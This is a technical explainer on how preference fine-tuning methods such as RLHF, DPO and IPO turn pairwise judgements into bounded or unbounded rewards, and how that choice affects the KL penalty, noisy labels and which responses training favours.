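# Bounded and unbounded preference-based rewards in language model fine-tuning

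## From pairwise preferences to a bounded or unbounded reward

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of large language models. A developer takes a model that can already follow instructions, collects judgements from people or other AI systems about which of two responses to a prompt is better, and adjusts the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and much later work follows the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT models. That method has three steps: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, training a separate reward model on the judgements, and reinforcement learning against the reward model. Late-stage training now includes more than RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert,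 2025) lists preference tuning alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Any method of this kind has to turn judgements into a reward, which is a number that training can increase. The reward may have a fixed range, as a probability does, or it may grow without limit. The choice affects how far training moves the model from its starting point, and how it behaves when the data are sparse or the reward is wrong.

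### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Because judges disagree, the theory uses a preference probability, which is the chance that a judge prefers one response to the other. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, treat the judge as a random draw from a population, so a probability of 0.8 means that four in five judges would choose that response. A training set rarely reveals this probability. If a pair has only one label, the observed frequency is 1 or 0, regardless of how the population is split.

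The usual bridge from preferences to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two. If we write each strength as e^r, the formula becomes

p(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any real number to the interval between 0 and 1. Its inverse is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), so the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between two rewards. Chess ratings work in much the same way. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, so a score of 3 is uninformative without another score to compare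 it with.

A reward model is normally a copy of the instruction-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score per response. Developers train it by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over the dataset. When the two scores are equal, the loss on a pair is 0.69. A gap of 2 in favour of the preferred response brings it down to 0.13, and a gap of 5 to 0.007. It reaches zero only in the limit of an infinite gap. For a pair on which all the recorded judgements agree, then, a wider gap always lowers the loss, and nothing in the formula marks a point at which the gap is wide enough.

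### The RLHF objective and its closed form

The last step of RLHF changes the language model itself. In this literature the model is a policy, π, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and β sets its price. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it has seen, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

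In practice developers pursue this objective with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy through repeated sampling and small updates. On paper, the problem has an exact solution. Dividing by β and changing the sign turns it into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between π and the distribution

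π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are identical. So π* is the optimum: the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of the reward over β.

Suppose, for example, that only two responses exist, that the reference policy gives the better one a probability of 0.2 and the worse one 0.8, and that the better one's reward is higher by 1. The starting odds are 1 to 4. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies these odds by e², about 7.4, which raises the better response's probability to 65%. With β = 1, it multiplies them by only e, about 2.7, which raises the probability to 40% and leaves the better response less likely than the worse one.

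### From the closed form to DPO

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum covers every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this computation with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model.

1. Take the logarithm of the closed form and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).
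2. Subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels.
3. Insert the difference into the Bradley–Terry model. The preference probability is now a function of π* and π_ref alone.
4. Replace the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and fit it to the data by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model.

The resulting loss on one pair is −log σ(βh), in the compact notation that *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) also uses, with

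h = log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

This h is the log-ratio margin. It measures how much further training has shifted the policy towards the preferred response than towards the rejected one. The quantity β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), called the implicit reward, replaces the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can express any set of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward can. DPO also uses less memory than classic RLHF. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that classic RLHF holds four models in memory at once, while DPO holds two. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas RLHF scores new responses as the policy changes.

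The four steps of the derivation work whichever response π* favours, and Azar and colleagues prove that the optimal policies of RLHF and DPO coincide whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore seems to go too far in arguing that the two methods share an objective only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response the higher probability of the two. That condition can fail when the reference policy strongly favours the other response, as in the example with β = 1. The paper's practical warning is still valid, because a low DPO loss means that the policy favours y_w more than the reference policy did, but the policy may still favour y_l.

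### What bounded and unbounded mean

A preference probability p lies between 0 and 1, but its log-odds go to infinity as p approaches 1. The log-odds are 0 at p = 0.5, 2.2 at 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point of probability, but it raises the log-odds slightly more than moving from 0.5 to 0.9 does.

Azar and colleagues turn this contrast into a family of objectives. They reward a response with Ψ(p), where p is the probability that a judge prefers it to an alternative and Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and they subtract the same KL penalty as before. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. If Ψ(p) = p, the result is identity preference optimisation (IPO), whose reward stays between 0 and 1.

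A bounded reward stays within a fixed finite range whatever the data or the policy. An unbounded reward has no such range, but its values can still all be finite. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that if there are finitely many prompts and responses and every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the ideal Bradley–Terry rewards are all finite, and some number B exceeds all their absolute values. But B depends on the preferences. If the most lopsided probability moves from 0.99 to 0.9999, the reward gap for that pair has to double, from 4.6 to 9.2, and no single B works for every dataset.

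The implicit reward of a response can never exceed −β·log π_ref(y|x), because the policy's probability cannot exceed 1. This upper bound may be high for a long response. With a reference probability of e^(−200) and β = 0.1, it is 20. The implicit reward has no lower bound, because the policy can push a response's probability arbitrarily close to zero, and h can therefore grow without limit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) counts an implicit reward as bounded when the ratio of policy to reference probability stays between two positive constants, a condition that fails if the policy collapses or drifts away from the reference distribution. Whether the condition holds depends on the policy that training reaches, since the DPO loss does not enforce it.

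Discussions of boundedness also run together the reward, the loss and the gradient, and a limit on one of them implies no limit on the others. DPO has an unbounded reward. Its loss cannot fall below zero, but it rises without limit as h becomes more negative. The slope of that loss with respect to h nevertheless always lies between −β and 0, so even a badly misordered pair pulls on the margin with limited force. In IPO, where the reward is bounded, the loss on a pair is (h − 1/(2β))², and neither this square nor its slope has a limit. With β = 0.1 and h = −100, the slope is about −0.1 for DPO and −210 for IPO. At h = −200, DPO's has barely changed and IPO's is −410. (The two losses are on different scales, so the growth matters here more than the absolute figures.)

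*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) describes direct methods as fitting the implicit reward gap, βh, to a target value. The bounded reward limits this target, which is infinite for DPO but 1/2 for IPO.

### Why RLHF falls into both classes

Some authors treat RLHF as the standard example of an unbounded reward, while others consider its resistance to extreme rewards an advantage over DPO. Both views have merit because they refer to different things.

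The ideal Bradley–Terry reward is unbounded. If every judge prefers y_w, the model fits the data only with an infinite reward gap, and the closed form then gives y_l a probability of zero for any β. A trained reward model does not reach an infinite gap because it has finite weights, it has seen a limited number of examples, and developers usually stop training early. Lambert reports that one pass over the data is the most common practice. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the RLHF policy close to the reference policy in practice, and that DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model. The trained model's scores are finite but still not bounded in the sense above, because nobody fixes their range in advance, and a policy in training may find responses that score far higher than anything in the preference data.

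The terminology is also confusing, because Lambert describes the reward model's output in one place as a probability and in another as a single logit, a number on the log-odds scale. Standard RLHF maximises the raw score, which yields a probability only after one takes the difference between two scores and applies the sigmoid.

Developers also process the scores before reinforcement learning begins, but only some of the common methods bound them. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO implementations subtract the mean of the rewards and divide by their standard deviation. The result is still unbounded, since a response ten standard deviations above the mean scores 10. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the optimal policy, and dividing the reward by s changes it in the same way as multiplying β by s. Clipping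 does bound the reward, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) examines it together with normalisation in PPO. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) test a version that cuts rewards off at one standard deviation either side of the mean. They propose applying a sigmoid to the difference between a response's score and a reference response's score, which turns the reward back into a preference probability.

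An RLHF system may therefore have a bounded or an unbounded reward, depending on how it processes the reward model's output before the policy update. Any bound applies only to the preference reward. PPO implementations commonly include the KL penalty in the reward they maximise, and the log-ratio in that penalty has no fixed limits.

| Method | Reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Bradley–Terry score | −∞ to ∞ in the ideal case; finite but not fixed in advance for a trained model |
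| DPO | Implicit reward | No lower limit; upper limit varies with the response |
| IPO | Preference probability | 0 to 1 |
| RLHF with a sigmoid reward | Sigmoid of the score relative to a reference response | 0 to 1 |

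## How a bounded reward keeps the KL penalty effective

The RLHF objective sets a reward against a KL penalty, and the penalty can restrain the policy only if the reward is finite. Azar and colleagues study this balance with the family of objectives introduced above, which they call Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO). For a single prompt, the aim is to maximise

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here the policy π generates y, and a fixed distribution μ generates the alternative y′. In practice μ is whatever model produced the responses that the judges compared. A response's reward is its average score against those alternatives:

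g(y) = E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))], with y′ coming from μ.

The closed-form solution for RLHF still holds with g in place of r, because g does not depend on the policy being trained. The optimal policy π*(y) is therefore proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(g(y)/β).

When Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of y over y′ equal r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) is r(y) minus the average reward under μ. That average is the same for every y and cancels in the normalisation, so the optimum is the same as for RLHF, and therefore for DPO. Azar and colleagues also prove that RLHF and DPO agree with each other even when no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences exactly, on the important condition that the reward-model loss reaches its minimum at finite rewards.

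If Ψ is the identity, g(y) is the win rate p(y ≻ μ), the probability that a judge prefers y to a random response from μ. IPO therefore maximises the preference probability itself rather than a proxy reward (*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, 2024). This win rate depends on μ. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, for preferences with a sufficiently regular order, shifting μ towards the higher-ranked responses widens the gaps that IPO puts between them. The Bradley–Terry optimum does not depend on μ, which enters it only through a constant that cancels.

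### Certain preferences and scarce labels

If judges always choose y over y′, the log-odds are infinite and, as noted above, the optimal policy never gives y′, whatever the value of β. The reason lies in the optimal odds of the losing response:

π*(y′)/π*(y) = (π_ref(y′)/π_ref(y))·exp(−(g(y) − g(y′))/β).

When the reward gap is infinite, the exponential is zero. Raising β doesn't change this, because infinity divided by any finite β is still infinity. The KL penalty therefore has no effect on the solution, even though it remains in the objective.

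Judges are seldom unanimous in practice, and the KL penalty still has some effect whenever the log-odds of the preference are finite. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 10, DPO's optimum would give the better response a probability of 99% only if the log-odds of the preference were about 46. That would mean roughly one dissenting judge in 10^20, which is more lopsided than any actual preference.

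Small samples of labels are often unanimous even when judges disagree. If four in five judges prefer y, three labels will all favour y 51% of the time (0.8³) and all favour the worse response 0.8% of the time. Ten labels will all favour y 11% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. A true preference of 0.8 may be too high an estimate, since *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that put incorrect or ambiguous labels at 20–40% of preference data. At a true preference of 0.6, three labels agree 28% of the time, and in almost a quarter of those cases they favour the worse response.

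Some public datasets have only one response pair and one label per prompt. *Explicit Preference Optimization* shows that on such data, the policy that minimises the DPO loss does not depend on the reference policy at any β. The policy that minimises the IPO loss still moves between the reference policy and the preferred response as β changes. DPO's also does this when the preference probabilities in the data are strictly between 0 and 1.

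When several pairs share responses, unanimity on each pair does not determine whether the Bradley–Terry scores are finite. They are finite when, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one recorded win over the other. Ford proved this in 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) restates it. DPO fits the same model, so the condition also applies to its implicit rewards. If a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, then a has never lost, and its score grows without bound. If c beats a instead, the three labels form a cycle. Each pair is still unanimous, but the best-fitting scores are finite and equal, so DPO's optimum is the reference policy. Scores therefore diverge when a response, or a group of responses, has never lost to the others or never beaten them, which is the case for every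 response in a dataset with one label per prompt.

### The two objectives on a pair of responses

The simplest comparison has two responses, with both π_ref and μ uniform, and y_1 always winning. DPO gives y_1 a probability of 1 at any β. For IPO, one first needs the win rates. Half the time the random opponent of y_1 is y_1 itself, which counts as a draw worth 1/2, and the other half it is y_2, which loses. The win rate of y_1 is therefore 3/4 and that of y_2 is 1/4. The gap is 1/2, so

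π*(y_1) = σ(1/(2β)).

If y_1 wins with probability p instead of always, the gap becomes p − 1/2. The table gives the optimal probability of y_1 for p = 0.8 and for p = 1. With only a few labels, p could easily be estimated as 1 when its true value is 0.8.

| β | DPO, p = 0.8 | DPO, p = 1 | IPO, p = 0.8 | IPO, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
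| 10 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

At β = 10, if the sampled labels all happen to favor the same response, DPO's optimal policy goes from nearly uniform to deterministic, while IPO's hardly changes. At β = 0.1, IPO's is nearly deterministic too. A bounded reward ensures that some value of β keeps the policy close to the reference, but the policy can still move far from it if β is too small.

The same β constrains the policy less in DPO than in IPO, because log-odds cover a wider range than win rates. At p = 0.8, DPO needs β = 4.6 to keep the policy as close to the reference as IPO does with β = 1, and at p = 1 no finite β is large enough.

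### Limits on the density ratio

The same reasoning gives a guarantee for any number of responses. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then exp(g(y)/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β). So does the normalising sum Z, because it is the average of exp(g/β) under the reference policy. Dividing the first by the second gives

exp(−1/β) ≤ π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(1/β).

The argument uses only the range of IPO's reward, so it also applies to any reward with range R, with R/β in place of 1/β. If R is infinite, the limits on the ratio are zero and infinity. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) calls the largest value of this ratio the concentrability of the optimal policy. It measures coverage, because where the ratio is large, the trained policy often gives responses that are rare in data from the reference policy.

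The strength of the guarantee depends on β. At β = 10, the ratio must lie between 0.90 and 1.11, so the policy can barely differ from the reference policy. At β = 1, the limits are 0.37 and 2.7. At β = 0.1, which *Explicit Preference Optimization* used for both DPO and IPO on dialogue data, the upper limit is about 22,000. In the worst case, a response that the reference policy gives once in 22,000 attempts could make up half of the trained policy's output.

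That worst case requires almost every response from the reference policy to lose to almost every response from μ. The limit is tighter if the compared responses also come from the reference policy. Whenever one of its responses beats another, the other loses, so the average win rate under π_ref is exactly 1/2. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so Z is at least exp(1/(2β)). This lowers the upper limit on the ratio to exp(1/(2β)), or about 148 at β = 0.1.

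The bounded reward also limits the KL divergence. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so at the optimum β·KL cannot exceed the gain in reward over the reference policy. When μ = π_ref, that gain is at most 1/2, so the divergence is at most 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1.

These figures refer to whole responses. A factor of 148 spread over 200 tokens (the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time) is an average change of only 2.5% per token. So even under the tighter limit, the responses a model produces can change a lot, although its predictions for each token may change little.

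### A loss for labelled pairs

No dataset contains the exact win rate of a response against μ, so IPO needs a loss that works with individual labels. Azar and colleagues start by dividing the closed form for y by the closed form for y′, which removes Z. In terms of the log-ratio margin, the optimum satisfies

h(y, y′) = (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ))/β

for every pair. The average squared difference between the two sides is a loss with its minimum at π*. They prove that this minimum is unique, provided that μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses.

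The win rates on the right-hand side are still unknown. Azar and colleagues replace their difference with the label I, which is 1 if the judge prefers y and 0 if the judge prefers y′. For any particular pair this looks wrong, because the average of I is p(y ≻ y′) and not a difference of win rates. It works only on average over all pairs, and the reason is that h separates into two parts. Write a(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h = a(y) − a(y′). When one expands the square, the policy and the target interact only through the average of their product. For the label, that average is

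E[h·I] = E[a(y)·p(y ≻ μ)] − E[a(y′)·(1 − p(y′ ≻ μ))] = E[a(y)·(2p(y ≻ μ) − 1)].

The true difference in win rates gives the same result, because y and y′ have the same distribution and the average win rate under μ is 1/2. The two losses therefore differ by a constant, so they have the same minimizer.

Each recorded preference also counts twice, since one can read it in either order. With the preferred response first, the target for h is 1/β. With the rejected response first, the target is 0. Averaging the two squares gives

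½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

The last term is a constant, and dropping it leaves the IPO loss given earlier. The published version multiplies this loss by β, which does not change where the minimum is. Training regresses the margin of every labelled pair toward 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1, and lowers any margin that exceeds this target.

IPO distinguishes close calls from clear ones when judges label the same pair many times. If a fraction q of them prefer the first response, the margin that minimises the loss is (2q − 1)/(2β). At β = 0.1, that is 5 for a unanimous pair, 3 for an 80–20 split and 0 for an even one. When a pair has only one label, IPO can't make this distinction, and *Margin Adaptive DPO* correctly objects that a single target for all pairs amplifies the signal from close calls and damps the signal from clear ones.

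Disagreement among the labels can also make DPO's target finite, even though its Ψ is unbounded. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) analyse what happens when a fraction ε of otherwise unanimous labels is flipped at random. IPO's target shrinks to (1 − 2ε)/(2β), while DPO's falls from infinity to log((1 − ε)/ε)/β, which is 13.9 for ε = 0.2 and β = 0.1. Label smoothing deliberately produces the same effect by training as if a small share of the labels were wrong.

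Sparse data weaken IPO's guarantee. The limits on the density ratio apply to the exact optimum, where every response has a win rate against the whole of μ. Suppose a dataset compares only a with b, b with c, and c with d. The loss can fit all three margins exactly, and the margin of a over d is then 3/(2β), which exceeds the exact optimum's maximum of 1/β. A longer chain of comparisons would make the margin larger. The penalty would still have an effect, because the margin would remain finite and shrink as β grows, but the 1/β limit would no longer hold.

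With one pair per prompt, the loss fixes the margin between two responses but does not determine the rest of the distribution. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, one of which the sampling policy μ never produces. Infinitely many policies minimise the loss, and they differ in how much probability they assign to that response. How close the trained policy stays to the reference policy then depends partly on where training starts and how the network generalises.

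### Tests with three responses and with 1,000

Azar and colleagues checked the argument on a toy problem with no prompt and three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. They collected one label for each pair: *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c*, and *a* beat *c*. The policy was a softmax over three adjustable numbers. They trained it with Adam for 18,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always producing *a*, at every β they tried. IPO's policy depended on β and stayed spread across the responses when β was large.

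Against a uniform μ, the three win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. With a uniform reference policy, the closed form for IPO's optimal policy puts the probability of *a* at 96% for β = 0.1, 45% for β = 1 and 34% for β = 10, so the policy spreads out as β increases.

A total ordering can easily arise by chance. If all three responses were equally good and each label were a coin toss, six of the eight possible outcomes would be total orderings and two would be cycles. DPO would therefore put all its probability on one response three-quarters of the time, even though none was better than the others. The experiment confirms the algebra, but it cannot show how a language model behaves, because fitting three free numbers involves no generalisation from one prompt to another.

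*Explicit Preference Optimization* reuses the three-response design, but with labels that are not unanimous. The preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reference policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With β = 0.00001, both DPO and IPO put all their probability on the best response, and with β = 100, both stay at the reference policy. β had no effect on DPO in the original test because the labels were unanimous.

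A second example from Azar and colleagues, about a response with no recorded win, is unusable as printed. Its dataset has one label with a beating b and one with b beating a, and c appears in neither. The gradients from these two labels cancel at the reference policy, so neither DPO nor IPO would move away from it. Yet Azar and colleagues report that DPO ignores the reference policy and that IPO gradually lowers the probability of the unobserved response. The preprint (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) has the same definition, so the mistake predates the proceedings version. The general point still holds, because by Ford's condition a response that has lost once and never won has no finite score, and DPO's loss keeps falling as that response's probability goes to zero.

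The appendix to the published paper has a better test of the same idea, with 1,000 responses that judges like equally, a uniform reference policy, and 1,000 labels on random pairs. Since no response is better than another, the right answer is to stay at the reference policy. Each response appears in two comparisons on average, and about 230 should have losses and no wins by chance. DPO pushed the probability of such responses as low as e^(−57) and concentrated on a few winners, and raising β made little difference. IPO also moved away from the uniform policy at low β, but came close to it as β increased. In a smaller version with 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 labels, both methods approached the uniform policy as labels accumulated, and IPO needed only a fraction as many labels as DPO.

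This set-up somewhat favors IPO because the reference policy was already optimal, so any method that stays near it will score well. The experiment is good evidence that IPO resists noise, but it doesn't measure how fast IPO learns a real preference.

### What IPO gives up when a preference is certain

Some preferences are certain. For example, every competent judge will choose a response that adds up a column of figures correctly over one that does not. With only these two responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, IPO's optimal policy still gives the wrong answer 38% of the time, while DPO's never does.

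The bound does more harm when the reference policy favours the wrong answer. IPO adds a fixed 1/(2β) to the reference policy's log-odds, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that this may be too little to reverse them. The loss can then be exactly zero while the policy still ranks the pair the wrong way round. Suppose the reference policy gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The correct answer then starts with log-odds of −6.9, and IPO at β = 0.1 adds 5, which raises its probability to only 13%. β would have to be below 0.072 for the correct answer to become the more likely one, and about 0.043 for it to reach 99%.

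A developer can lower β, but β applies to every pair in the dataset, including those whose labels agree only by chance. With one label per pair, the developer cannot tell from the data whether a preference is certain or the label came out that way by chance. DPO treats both cases as certain, while IPO treats both as moderate evidence. Which error is worse depends on how noisy the labels are and how good the reference policy is.

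DPO and IPO share a problem caused by using a single β for all prompts. *Explicit Preference Optimization* considers a reference policy that is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Under mild assumptions, any loss from a broad class that includes DPO and IPO will make the policy worse on the ideal prompts if it improves the policy on the poor ones. IPO limits the damage because its target margin is finite, but its loss pushes the policy toward that margin even where no change is needed.

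A more effective penalty also doesn't guarantee better responses. *Explicit Preference Optimization* trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to 805 questions. The win rate, corrected for length, was 16.7% with DPO and 13.3% with IPO, compared with 4.0% before preference training. This one comparison can't isolate the effect of a bounded reward, particularly because the same β restrains the two methods differently. But the result is consistent with Azar and colleagues' own caveat that developers can stop training early, and that a DPO run that ends after a finite number of steps never reaches the degenerate optimum.

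## When bounded and unbounded objectives favour different responses

A bounded reward limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. It could also change which response is best under the objective. Whether it does depends on how well the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and how the training data pair the responses.

### Agreement under Bradley–Terry

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, p(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) increases with r(y) for every opponent y′. Applying a strictly increasing Ψ preserves that order, and so does averaging over opponents. The response with the highest r therefore has the highest average Ψ(p) for every strictly increasing Ψ and every comparison distribution μ, as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy*. Without a KL penalty, the identity and the log-odds have the same optimum, which is always giving that response.

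With a KL penalty, ranking responses by π*/π_ref still gives the same order as ranking them by r. But at the same β, the policy can move further from π_ref when Ψ is the log-odds than when it is the identity. If there are only two responses, using a lower β for the identity removes this difference. With three or more, there may be no single β that removes it, because Ψ also changes the relative sizes of the reward gaps between responses.

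Zhang and Ranganath also argue that the only sound way to score a model from preference data is the average of Ψ(p), where p is the preference probability. They require the score for a single pair of responses to rise with p, and the score for a mixture of responses, prompts or opponents to be the weighted average of its parts. These conditions leave the choice of Ψ open, so they don't settle whether the reward should be bounded.

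### Two candidates that the objectives rank differently

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 78% of the time. A population can break this rule even when each of its members follows it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that one Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of people with different rewards.

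When the model does not hold, the choice of Ψ can change which candidate wins. Suppose judges compare candidates A and B with the same two responses, c and d, equally often. A beats c with probability 0.99 and d with probability 0.45, while B beats each with probability 0.75.

| Candidate | Against c | Against d | Mean probability | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 2.2 |
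| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.1 |

The identity favours B because A's probability of being preferred is 0.24 higher than B's against c but 0.30 lower against d. The log-odds favour A because, on that scale, the gain is 3.5 and the loss only 1.3. No Bradley–Terry rewards could produce these figures, since B's results imply that c and d are equally good, while A's imply that d is far better than c.

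### Why DPO follows the win rate

The log-odds version of ΨPO favours A, but DPO may not, because the two are only guaranteed to have the same optimum under Bradley–Terry. DPO fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons at once instead of averaging log-odds, and the fit has to compromise when no set of rewards matches every comparison.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of how that compromise ranks the responses. Suppose both responses in a pair come independently from μ. Setting the derivative of the reward-model loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives

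E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = p(y ≻ μ), with z drawn from μ.

The fitted model must therefore reproduce each response's average win rate, even if its predictions for individual pairs are wrong. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a higher win rate always means a higher fitted reward. Voting theorists call this average win rate the Borda score, and on balanced data it is equivalent to counting total wins. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry did.

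DPO fits the same model through its implicit reward, so π*/π_ref ranks responses by win rate, which is IPO's reward. In the example above, if the four pairs (A and B, each against c and d) are equally common, the fitted reward of B exceeds that of A by about 0.17. DPO therefore favours B, as IPO does, whereas the log-odds objective favours A. This is because the derivative depends on differences between probabilities, so a win rate of 0.99 can pull a reward up only by as much as it exceeds the model's prediction, however large its log-odds are.

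The result requires a finite best fit and a reward that can vary freely from one response to another. It does not determine magnitudes, so DPO and IPO can rank the responses in the same order and still move the policy by very different amounts.

### The four-response example

Azar and colleagues report an experiment that seems to contradict this. They built the preference table below for four responses, where each entry is the probability that the response on the left beats the one at the top. They then trained a policy with each method, using a uniform reference policy, and found that at β = 0.1 IPO favoured y4 while DPO favoured y1. They attribute DPO's choice to the 0.99 in the first row.

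| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Row sum | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 | 0.60 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 | −1.15 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 | −0.27 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 0.82 |

Under uniform sampling, both the row sums and the mean log-odds rank y4 first. DPO ranks by win rate, so it should favour y4 too. The reported result follows from the printed table only if the sampling was uneven.

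Changing μ cannot explain it if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same μ, because DPO and IPO then rank the responses identically. Unequal pair frequencies can explain it. If the pair y1 and y2 appears more than about 22 times as often as each of the other five pairs, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model ranks y1 above y4. IPO's squared loss still ranks y4 first however often that pair appears, although y4's lead becomes very small. The account of the experiment doesn't mention such an imbalance.

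Another possibility is that the run labelled DPO optimised the log-odds objective directly. That objective favours y1 once y2 makes up more than 30% of the opponents (with the others equally common), whereas the identity objective favours y4 until y2 reaches 58%. Even with uniform opponents, the two objectives could disagree in the same way if the probabilities were estimated from labels. With 50 labels comparing y1 with y2, y1 wins every comparison 61% of the time, which makes its estimated mean log-odds infinite. Azar and colleagues' explanation fits this objective better than it fits DPO. Their example shows how sensitive log-odds are to a single entry, since replacing 0.99 with 0.996 would put y1 first under uniform sampling, but it is weak evidence that DPO and IPO choose different responses.

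### Cyclic preferences and Nash learning

The first three responses in the table form a cycle in which y1 usually beats y2, y2 usually beats y3, and y3 usually beats y1. A single reward cannot represent a cycle, because it would have to put each response above the next and the last above the first. Each response still has a win rate, but which response has the highest depends on the opponents. If we leave out y4, y1 has the highest win rate against a uniform μ, at 58%. If most opponents were y1, the best response would be y3, and a policy that always gives y1 loses to y3 three times in four.

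Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) replaces the fixed μ with an opponent that is also trying to win. It seeks the policy π whose win rate against its strongest opponent π′ is as high as possible:

max over π, min over π′, of p(π ≻ π′).

In the regularised version, each side has its own KL penalty. Without the penalty, the game is symmetric and the solution wins at least half the time against any opponent. For the three-response cycle, the solution gives y1 and y2 about a quarter of the time each and y3 about half the time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that the inventors of NLHF considered this kind of diversity an advantage over reward-based methods. The diversity depends on the preferences, though. If y4 is available, it beats every other response, so the unpenalised solution always gives y4.

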